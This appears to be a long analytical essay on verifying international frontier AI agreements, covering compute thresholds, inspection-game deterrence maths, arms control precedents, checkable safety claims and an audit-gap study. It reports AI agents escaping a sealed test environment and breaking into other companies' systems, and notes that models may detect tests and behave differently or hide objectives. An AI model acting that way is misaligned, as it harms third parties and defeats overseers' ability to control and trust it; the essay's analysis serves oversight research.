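# Verification, evaluation standards and accountability for frontier AI between states

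## Background: frontier AI, states and the need for proof

Verification of frontier AI means checking claims about the most capable AI systems with evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. A government may want such checks on a company in its own territory, but verification between states is harder. Two rivals might both be safer if neither builds a certain kind of system, or if both test their systems before release, yet either would fall behind if it held back alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own development unless they can trust others to do the same, so the ability to check compliance could determine whether they reach agreements at all. Nuclear arms control has had decades to refine its verification methods, whereas those for AI are a few years old and engineers have yet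 to build or stress-test many of them.

### What a frontier model is and where it leaves traces

Frontier AI refers to general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so the threshold rises as models improve. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes models that reason through complex problems, write software, and power agents (programs that use digital tools on their own).

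A model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and software adjusts the weights after each error. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful, honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. Running the finished model is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

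Most verification proposals start with compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for both training and inference. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for this. Frontier training requires compute, and the amount it uses has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are bulky and hard to hide. Governments can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute can be measured. Finally, few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

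A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law SB 53, would occupy about 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, for a little over three months. This assumes that each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the run would need about 1/670 of it. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the total, so an inspector who watched only these developers would probably miss most of the world's AI computing power.

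The chips sit in data centres, which often draw enough power for outsiders to notice, but finding a data centre does not reveal what it computes. The weights are more direct evidence of what a developer has made, and they are also what a rival would most like to steal. Training code, data and saved intermediate results record how the weights were produced, so an inspector with access to them could repeat part of the computation and compare the results. Staff may know things that no declared file contains, such as whether an unreported project exists. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods that states could start soonest, since they need little new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are.

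Techniques for inferring a model's properties from its internal workings are still too weak to convince another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, and even developers struggle to confirm many properties of their own models. For now, evidence of what a model can do has to come mainly from tests.

### From rule to consequence

The Board defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, it extends this from actions to many kinds of claims, including claims about the properties of a training run, the results of a safety test and the uses of a deployed model. It also requires that the check not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information.

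A government can attest to what its own companies do, but a rival government would have little reason to believe it. Between states, evidence has to persuade someone who assumes that the other side may cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party whose conduct is in question and "verifier" for the party that checks it. In an agreement between two states, each would have both roles.

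Several other terms are closely related to verification. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a developer can run one unobserved. An audit is an independent assessment of a developer's claims, systems and practices that draws on non-public information, and it may include repeating the developer's evaluations. A standard is a written specification of how to do or measure something, so that laboratories that follow it get comparable results. Accountability is a duty to answer to someone who can judge the answer and impose a consequence.

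These pieces form a chain that starts with a rule. Someone must turn the rule into a checkable claim, a statement precise enough that named evidence would confirm or refute it. Evaluations and audits supply the evidence, someone judges it, and a consequence follows. Standards define what the claim means and how to gather evidence for it. Verification covers the steps from claim to judgement, and accountability requires both the judgement and the consequence.

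A laboratory can meet a measurable limit without achieving the limit's purpose. Kaplan recounts that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The purpose is, roughly, to stop AI capabilities from outpacing oversight. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a developer could use that stage to make a model much better at writing code without changing the loss. The developer could then truthfully claim to be within the limit even if the model's capabilities had outpaced its oversight. Baker and colleagues see the same gap in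 any technical limit, because proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train does not show whether that number is related to the danger.

Evidence about compliance is often ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from a request for clarification, to a focused investigation, to a temporary halt of the data centre or a partial penalty. A state may also refuse inspections. In nuclear non-proliferation, the other parties can presume that a refusal hides a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The nuclear regime also separates judging the evidence from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, primarily through the UN Security Council.

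### An example agreement

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, both home to frontier developers, sign an agreement with four clauses:

1. Each state declares every training run above a set size before the run begins.
2. Each state permits the release of a model above an agreed danger line only after agreed tests.
3. The model in service is the model that went through the tests.
4. Each state reports serious incidents to the other within 72 hours.

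Clause 1 resembles an arrangement the Board describes in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that provide the chips verify the notice before granting access. Compliance is easy to claim but hard to verify. If A declares a run and misdescribes it, B at least has something to examine, but if A declares nothing, B has to establish that no such run took place anywhere in A's territory or on chips that A's developers rent abroad.

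The compute threshold is also a weak point. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. By the calculation above, inspectors would then have to find training runs as small as 3,000 chips running for three months.

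In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models and that the strongest probably used more compute. He added that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that a model that had needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need about 10^26 with the newest training methods. If that is right, counting compute still works for the strongest models, but A and B would have to cut their threshold to a third to keep catching the same ability, and then keep revising it.

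Clause 2 runs into trouble earlier, when the rule has to be turned into a claim, because danger has no unit of measurement. Baker and colleagues suggest tests of how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, but concede that existing evaluations of risks and safeguards are limited. A and B would have to agree on the tests, the score that marks the line, and the elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. If A's testers ask a few plain questions while B's spend weeks building tools for the model, the same weights can fall on opposite sides of the line. The clause also covers only release, so A could withhold a model from the public and still run it at scale for cyber attacks or risky research, which checks on public products would not reveal.

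Clause 3 contains the most exact claim of the four. Comparing short digital fingerprints shows whether two files of weights are identical, but B cannot easily know whether the chips that serve A's users are running the file with the right fingerprint. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo includes a nearly identical clause among its examples of claims that technology could prove, though Amodo builds such technology and has an interest in the answer. B could send questions to A's public service and compare the replies, but A might recognise the test questions and route them to the approved model. A could also keep the tested weights and remove the filters around them. Better evidence has to come from inside A's data centres, where A keeps its most valuable secrets. Expert estimates for hardware that could provide this evidence between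 states range from two years' work to impossible.

Clause 4 depends on reports from the party with the most reason to keep quiet. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment onto the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Had this happened in state A, it would be unclear when the 72 hours began, because the escape, the first alarm and the point at which staff understood what had happened could be days apart. The parties would also need to agree whether an escape that harmed nobody counts as serious. Applying the clause would therefore require judgement. It would also depend on the consequences of reporting, because a state that is penalised for every honest report will probably send fewer of them.

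The clauses also affect one another. One of the hacked companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone had left that incident outside regulation. If clause 4 covered only the models that clause 1 obliges A to declare, B might never hear of a similar escape. Some governments have begun to set reporting duties for their own companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that deal with incident reporting.

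### The July 2026 open letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that governments and industry may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to back an international push for the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

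The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for tools but does not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported it as a call to prepare for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI backed the effort as a company, and its statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

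The signatories' reasoning implies a need for verification, though the letter does not use the word. If competition keeps each party from slowing down alone, each will want proof that the others are slowing down too. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer calls verification tools essential where trust is scarce. Singer also calls the science nascent and thinks it is unclear what is technically possible or which tools would be most useful.

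By mid-September, the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, judged that President Trump was not interested in implementing such pacing, and Beijing had dismissed Amodei's new call to slow down as fearmongering. Singer thinks China's position may well change if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

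## When checking is good enough for an agreement to hold

Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could make more cooperation possible between the United States and China.

The argument has four premises. First, states A and B both prefer joint restraint to a race. Second, each would still do best by advancing in secret while the other held back. Third, neither can see enough from outside to rule out such cheating. Fourth, some feasible check would detect cheating often and early enough to make it a worse choice than complying. If all four premises are true, the check lets A and B sign an agreement that both want and neither could otherwise trust.

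In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses illustrative scores to show why a state might break an agreement to pause frontier AI development. Each state scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it scores 0.6 and the other scores 3.2. Without checks, each state scores higher by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1.0.

Verification can remove the fear of cheating as a reason to refuse an agreement, but it cannot make a government want one. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that China and Russia are not interested in stability as the United States defines it, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. If that is right, even perfect inspection would be useless. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties during the Cold War, and an analysis in War on the Rocks concludes from a broader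 range of cases that arms control is possible when relations are tense.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that A gains G if it cheats and B does not find out, and loses L if B does. Both are measured against what A would get by complying, so complying scores zero. If B detects cheating with probability p, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

A has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which is true when

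p ≥ G / (G + L)

If state A gains G = 4 from undetected cheating and loses L = 6 when caught, the probability of detection, p, must be at least 0.4 to deter it. If G rises to 20 and L stays at 6, p must be at least 20/26, or about 0.77. A check that catches 40 per cent of violations would then leave A with an expected profit of 9.6 from cheating. State B could restore deterrence without better detection by raising L to 30. L depends on sanctions and other penalties, and on what A loses once B stops complying too.

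Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control and a version of it for ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A fare dodger saves the fare if nobody checks and pays a fine if somebody does. The inspectors therefore need to check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures came close to this, although regular fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors.

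Detection does not have to be near certain to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a state that cheats undetected ends up 0.7 better off than if it had cooperated, and one that is caught ends up 1.5 worse off, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough. But at that level, 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed. The threshold assumes a government that weighs gains and losses by their probability, and one that misjudges the odds or likes risk may cheat anyway. Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection the state believes it faces, which may differ from the true one.

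Several weak checks can together make detection likely. If each inspection has a one-in-five chance of catching a hidden training run, three independent inspections have a 49 per cent chance of catching it and seven have a 79 per cent chance. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a trick that fools one inspector may fool all of them.

Nobody can measure G and L for a real state, so the formula is better for comparing agreements than for certifying one. After decades of nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that better detection deters more.

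### Detection has to come in time

Catching A after it has won does B little good. Breakout time is the time between starting a violation and gaining a decisive benefit from it, so an agreement also needs

detection time + response time < breakout time

If A could gain a decisive advantage in six months and B needed two months to confirm a violation and respond, B would have to detect it within four months. Only detections that meet this deadline count towards p.

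The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium three to twelve. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) compares these times with the agency's detection goals of one month, three months and a year, respectively. For plutonium metal, the goal allowed detection weeks after the components were finished. Cochran argues that even one month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The best-developed inspection system in the world is therefore too slow for the most dangerous material, at least when a state has prepared everything else.

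For AI, breakout time may also shrink while both sides comply. Gan models a pause in which the weaker state is six months behind and both countries keep installing chips. A secret programme launched at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. One launched a year later would need 8.6 months, and one launched after two years would need 5.7, because it would have more chips. Detection within a year might look adequate when the agreement is signed, but if a programme launched a year later were found after ten months, it would be too late.

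As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, monitors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching it. In Gan's example, the required detection rate roughly doubles over two years, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than either side gains from the deal. If restarting development takes two months, that point comes at 10.9 months. If the two states have equal capability and equal compute, and a six-month lead would be decisive, the agreement fails from the first day.

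Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates mean little. The mechanism depends less on those choices. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, a state can keep the same visible lead and still lose time to respond. This gives A and B a reason to limit the growth of their chip stocks as well as their training runs.

### When the alarm is wrong

B also has to decide how much to trust an alarm. Suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in any given year, and B's check catches 90 per cent of cheating but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. Over 1,000 such years, A cheats in 50 on average, and B gets 45 correct alarms. The 950 honest years produce 47.5 false alarms, so about 49 per cent of all alarms are correct.

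So a check that sounds excellent would leave B unsure whether to punish A. Successful deterrence makes this problem worse. If it cuts the chance of cheating to 1 per cent, only about 15 per cent of alarms are correct.

A second, independent check with the same error rates helps a great deal. If B acts only when both checks raise an alarm, it is right about 94 per cent of the time. However, B then catches only 81 per cent of cheating, just above the 77 per cent needed when G = 20 and L = 6. The second check also takes time, and B may not have much.

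False alarms weaken the incentive to comply too, since an honest state may suffer anyway. If they occur at rate a and each costs an honest state F, Avenhaus's model gives a requirement of

p ≥ (G + aF) / (G + L)

With G = 4, L = 6, a = 0.05 and F = 3, this raises p only from 0.40 to 0.415. The greater difficulty in the model is that the inspector loses something when an inspection goes wrong, so an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to stop inspecting. Avenhaus finds that compliance can hold if the inspector credibly commits in advance to a level of checking.

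An inspected state can also exploit the inspector's effort to avoid false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines a way to check naval reactors by detecting antineutrinos, particles that reactor fuel emits. Because the design caps false positives at 5 per cent, the host country can choose an arrangement that forces the inspectors to raise their alarm threshold. This lowers their chance of detecting a real diversion. A could similarly make its legitimate computing irregular, so that B has to tolerate more odd readings.

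### What an inspector learns besides compliance

Higher detection rates usually require more access, and that access reveals more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring secret arming requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no inspection regime will satisfy both sides.

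Before the 2003 war, Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Inspections could also have put Saddam Hussein in danger. He lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI agreement that treated every refusal of access as a violation could repeat that mistake.

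Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors on the ground. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they might have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. An AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but outsiders can't tell what it is computing, just as they couldn't tell what an aircraft factory would make next year.

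Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in all three settings they study, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That is good evidence that the problem is common, but it does not show that the trade-off alone stopped each deal. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is also integrated with other valuable activities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, though control of superintelligence development might succeed even under an imperfect trade-off.

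I would expect the problem to be sharper for A and B than for nuclear rivals in one respect.

An inspector who reads A's training code to check clause 1 may learn something that B's developers can use the next day, whereas knowing the location of a missile silo helps mainly in a war. A neutral inspectorate could help if both states trusted it to keep secrets, but Iraq's experience shows why they might not. The alternative is to design checks that reveal less, which Baker and colleagues call confidentiality-preserving checks.

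### What the arms treaties did

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, shows that such a design can rescue a negotiation. Satellites could not reliably track the missiles because they were mobile. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. The two sides later agreed to narrower access, including a sensor at a production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that negotiators knew the system could miss some violations and judged it good enough. The comparison with AI breaks down because a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail and has a recognisable size, whereas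 A can copy weights over a network and a dangerous model looks much like a harmless one from outside.

The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons went further. Under START I, inspectors kept a permanent presence at certain sites and examined every vehicle large enough to carry an item the treaty limited (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Its successor, New START, used periodic inspections and data exchanges. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits, but this became harder to confirm. Satellites could still monitor missile forces, which change slowly. If A expelled B's inspectors, B might still see that a data centre was running but would quickly lose track of what it was running.

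Rivals can test a verification method together before relying on it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured the yield of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with facilitating progress on arms control agreements. A and B could likewise test their equipment on an obsolete model, whose leak would do little harm. But unlike explosive yield, which is a physical quantity, a model's danger has no agreed unit, and a method that works on one generation of chips may fail on the next.

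IAEA safeguards are the closest precedent for clause 1. Inspectors check the nuclear material a country has declared and look for undeclared material and activities across the country. The agency strengthened its search for undeclared material and activities in the 1990s after discovering such activities in some states. Even so, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. Whistleblowers and intelligence may similarly have to expose hidden training runs.

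Nuclear accounting also has a natural unit. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and nobody can copy plutonium. Cochran and colleagues at an American environmental group argued that the figure should be about an eighth of that, so even this threshold is disputed. With AI, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the same ability. The politics also differ. The strictest nuclear safeguards apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers offer a list of facilities for the agency to choose from. A and B would be asking the leading powers to accept the stricter treatment.

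Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of another member's site. Inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of notification, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Wasil and colleagues also describe the limits of these powers. Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and the other members responded by suspending some of its rights. In AI, 12 hours could be long enough to stop a training run, move the model weights and replace the records. The requesting state would also have to know which building to name.

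The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme that defectors revealed. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol because it feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. AI companies would have similar reasons to object. But frontier training is easier to find than a small biological laboratory, as long as it needs large clusters of chips. The biological case is therefore a better guide to the politics of inspecting AI than to whether inspection is technically feasible.

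### Are the stakes too high?

None of these treaties governed a technology that was expected to give its first owner lasting dominance over everyone else. Some people expect that of superintelligent AI, and if a government believes it, G becomes enormous. With L still at 6 and G at 600, p would have to exceed 0.99. Other states may also be unable to impose the penalty once the cheating state is dominant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the gains from cheating may appear very large.

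In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, B would notice A's violation at once and respond as it would have done without a deal, so A would gain nothing by signing and then cheating. The difficulty is therefore how much access A can safely grant, rather than how strong the temptation is. That difficulty remains, since nobody yet has a way to watch frontier AI that closely without exposing secrets.

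Faster checks could also reduce what a state gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time verification would make it harder for a defector to build a large lead. A cheat would then need to complete a decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a simpler method, placing inspectors alongside laboratory and data centre staff, could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but less so for a secret cluster.

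Breaking out of an agreement is also worth less if winning is dangerous. Gan's example assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If the other numbers stayed the same, a 34 per cent risk would make a successful breakout worth no more than cooperation, which would remove the temptation to cheat. This works only if the government in question believes the risk is that high.

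The objection is strongest for a long pause between near-equals, where a short lead might be decisive and checks are slow. It is weaker against much of the agreement between A and B. Hiding an incident under clause 4 might save A only some embarrassment, so a modest chance of exposure could deter it. Hiding a training run under clause 1 could be worth far more to A. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put the most effort where the violator would gain most, which for B means looking for A's undeclared runs.

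## Which safety claims can be checked, and by what evidence

B's inspectors would learn nothing from checking a claim that no evidence could settle, even if they concentrated on the violation A was most tempted to commit. "This model is safe" is such a claim, because nobody has said what would refute it. A and B would have to replace it with narrower claims, which fall into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | What A might claim | What B would need |
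|---|---|---|
| Quantity | This training run used fewer than 10^25 operations. | Records of the chips and their running time, and a way to find computing that A left out |
| Identity | The model in service is the one that went through the tests. | Matching fingerprints of the weights, and proof that the chips serving users run that file |
| Process | Testers ran all the agreed tests before release. | Complete logs that nobody could alter afterwards, or a trusted witness |
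| Ability | The model cannot give a novice useful help with a chemical weapon. | Results from testers who tried hard to get that help |
| Disposition | The model has no hidden objective. | Evidence from the model's internal workings, which nobody can yet read well enough |

A claim about a quantity depends on what is counted. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Without such a rule, A could stop counting at the end of pretraining and truthfully report a smaller number.

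Identity and process claims concern events inside a computer, so watching the building does little to check them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. It still concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment in equipment.

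Cryptography supplies some of the tools for checking safety claims. One side could run an agreed program on private data and prove to the other that the right program ran on the right data, revealing only the result. An article in Lawfare presents this as a way for the United States and China to check each other without giving up secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing points to tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

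Such a proof covers only the claim it was made for. Amodo recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of checkable claims and let the developer withhold everything else, including the weights, the training data and the test questions. If A withholds the questions, B can confirm that A ran a test but can't judge whether the test was any good.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

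One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and anyone can download the proofs and check them by computer within minutes (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). A sceptic therefore doesn't have to trust OpenAI to accept that the proofs are correct. The proofs don't show how much help the model had in finding them, which is a separate claim about process.

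When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions, tools or number of tries. To show that a model cannot do something, testers would have to rule out every feasible way of getting it to do so, but they can try only a small share of them. The finding can also become outdated, because a model that fell below the danger threshold may cross it if somebody later builds better software around the same weights.

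The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers evaluating frontier abilities a difficult, unsolved problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification suggests that evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed frontier development. A and B would then need their agreement in place before they had tests good enough to run it.

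The difficulty also affects who should do the testing. A wants its model to fall below the line, so A's testers have little reason to keep trying after the model fails a task. B's testers do have reason to keep trying, because one clear success would show that the model is above the line.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose that testers ask a model for forbidden help 3,000 times and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time comes from

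(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials, so a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million of them. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

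Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the harm. It probably isn't if an attacker needs only one success, because someone who could make 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the testers have only 100 independent trials. Their bound is then about 3 per cent, which is 30 times higher.

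The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of real use is of a kind the testers never tried, such as very long conversations or requests in a rare language. The model might fail every time in those cases, which would raise the bound for all use from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Even a million trials of the same sort without a failure would leave the bound just above 1 per cent. Models may also detect tests and behave differently in them, which weakens the evidence however many trials there are.

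### From queries to weights

Testers can learn more if they see more than a model's answers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a scale of access that they take from earlier work by Stephen Casper and colleagues:

1. With behavioural access, testers send queries and see only the outputs.
2. With "outside-the-box" access, they also read documents, such as descriptions of the model's design and summaries of its training data.
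3. With grey-box access, they see some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement or inside a secure computing environment.
4. With white-box access, they have the full weights, the training data and the training process.
5. With state-embedded access, a government body uses its legal powers to obtain privileged access.

State-embedded access fits poorly as the highest level of access, because it describes who is examining the model, while the other levels describe what an examiner can see. An official with broad powers might still only send queries to the model. For A and B, deeper access also means exposing more secrets, up to the model's weights.

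Access to a model's internals allows new kinds of test, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that testers train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to detect something such as deception. In an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, though, about 9 per cent of such a probe's alarms would be correct.

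Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind contest to uncover hidden objectives, in which teams with interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) did much better than a team without access to the data. Outside evaluators seldom have the access that these experiments required. The experiments also concern deception and objectives that were actually present. If a probe finds nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or the testers may have built the wrong probe.

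### The audit gap

A model that hides an objective throughout its tests behaves the same in them as a model without that objective. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests, however good, therefore cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that governments increasingly ask for this kind of evidence anyway. They use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get.

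The inventory used to look for this gap covers 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, standards and guidelines that 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019. The other four, included for comparison, are a 2019 OECD recommendation, a UN General Assembly resolution, the vetoed California bill SB 1047 and developers' own safety frameworks.

For each instrument, the study recorded what developers are asked to document or test, what would have to be true of a model for that to be possible, what evidence is accepted, and how much access that evidence requires. It compared the required access with the deepest access that four established evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A green rating means that the evaluators' access is enough. Amber means that a controlled arrangement for deeper access could close the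 gap, and red means that evaluators do not yet have the necessary access at scale.

Sixteen rows are amber. Three are red: SB 53, SB 1047 and a group of articles in the EU's AI Act. (Seth and Sankarapu refer to four red rows, but seem to count SB 1047 twice.) Singapore's AI Verify, which combines a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is part green and part amber. It does well because most of its claims are about things tests can measure, such as bias and robustness against specified inputs. The UN resolution has no colour.

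The colours depend heavily on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement of what each law implicitly assumes about a model. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same access code, behavioural plus documents, but SB 53 is red and the Korean law is amber. Some evaluators already have both kinds of access, so the formula alone would not obviously make either law red.

They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative. They checked only four rows against the legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. Their main finding, that in no instrument can evaluators check every claim with the access they have, still held when five debatable amber rows changed colour. But this test assumes that the laws imply the claims in the first place, and a different reader might not find them there at all.

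### Checking the account of SB 53

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue under this provision, which Public.Law reproduces in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Seth and Sankarapu wrongly state that the law has no civil penalties, although SB 53 is one of the four rows they checked against the legal text.

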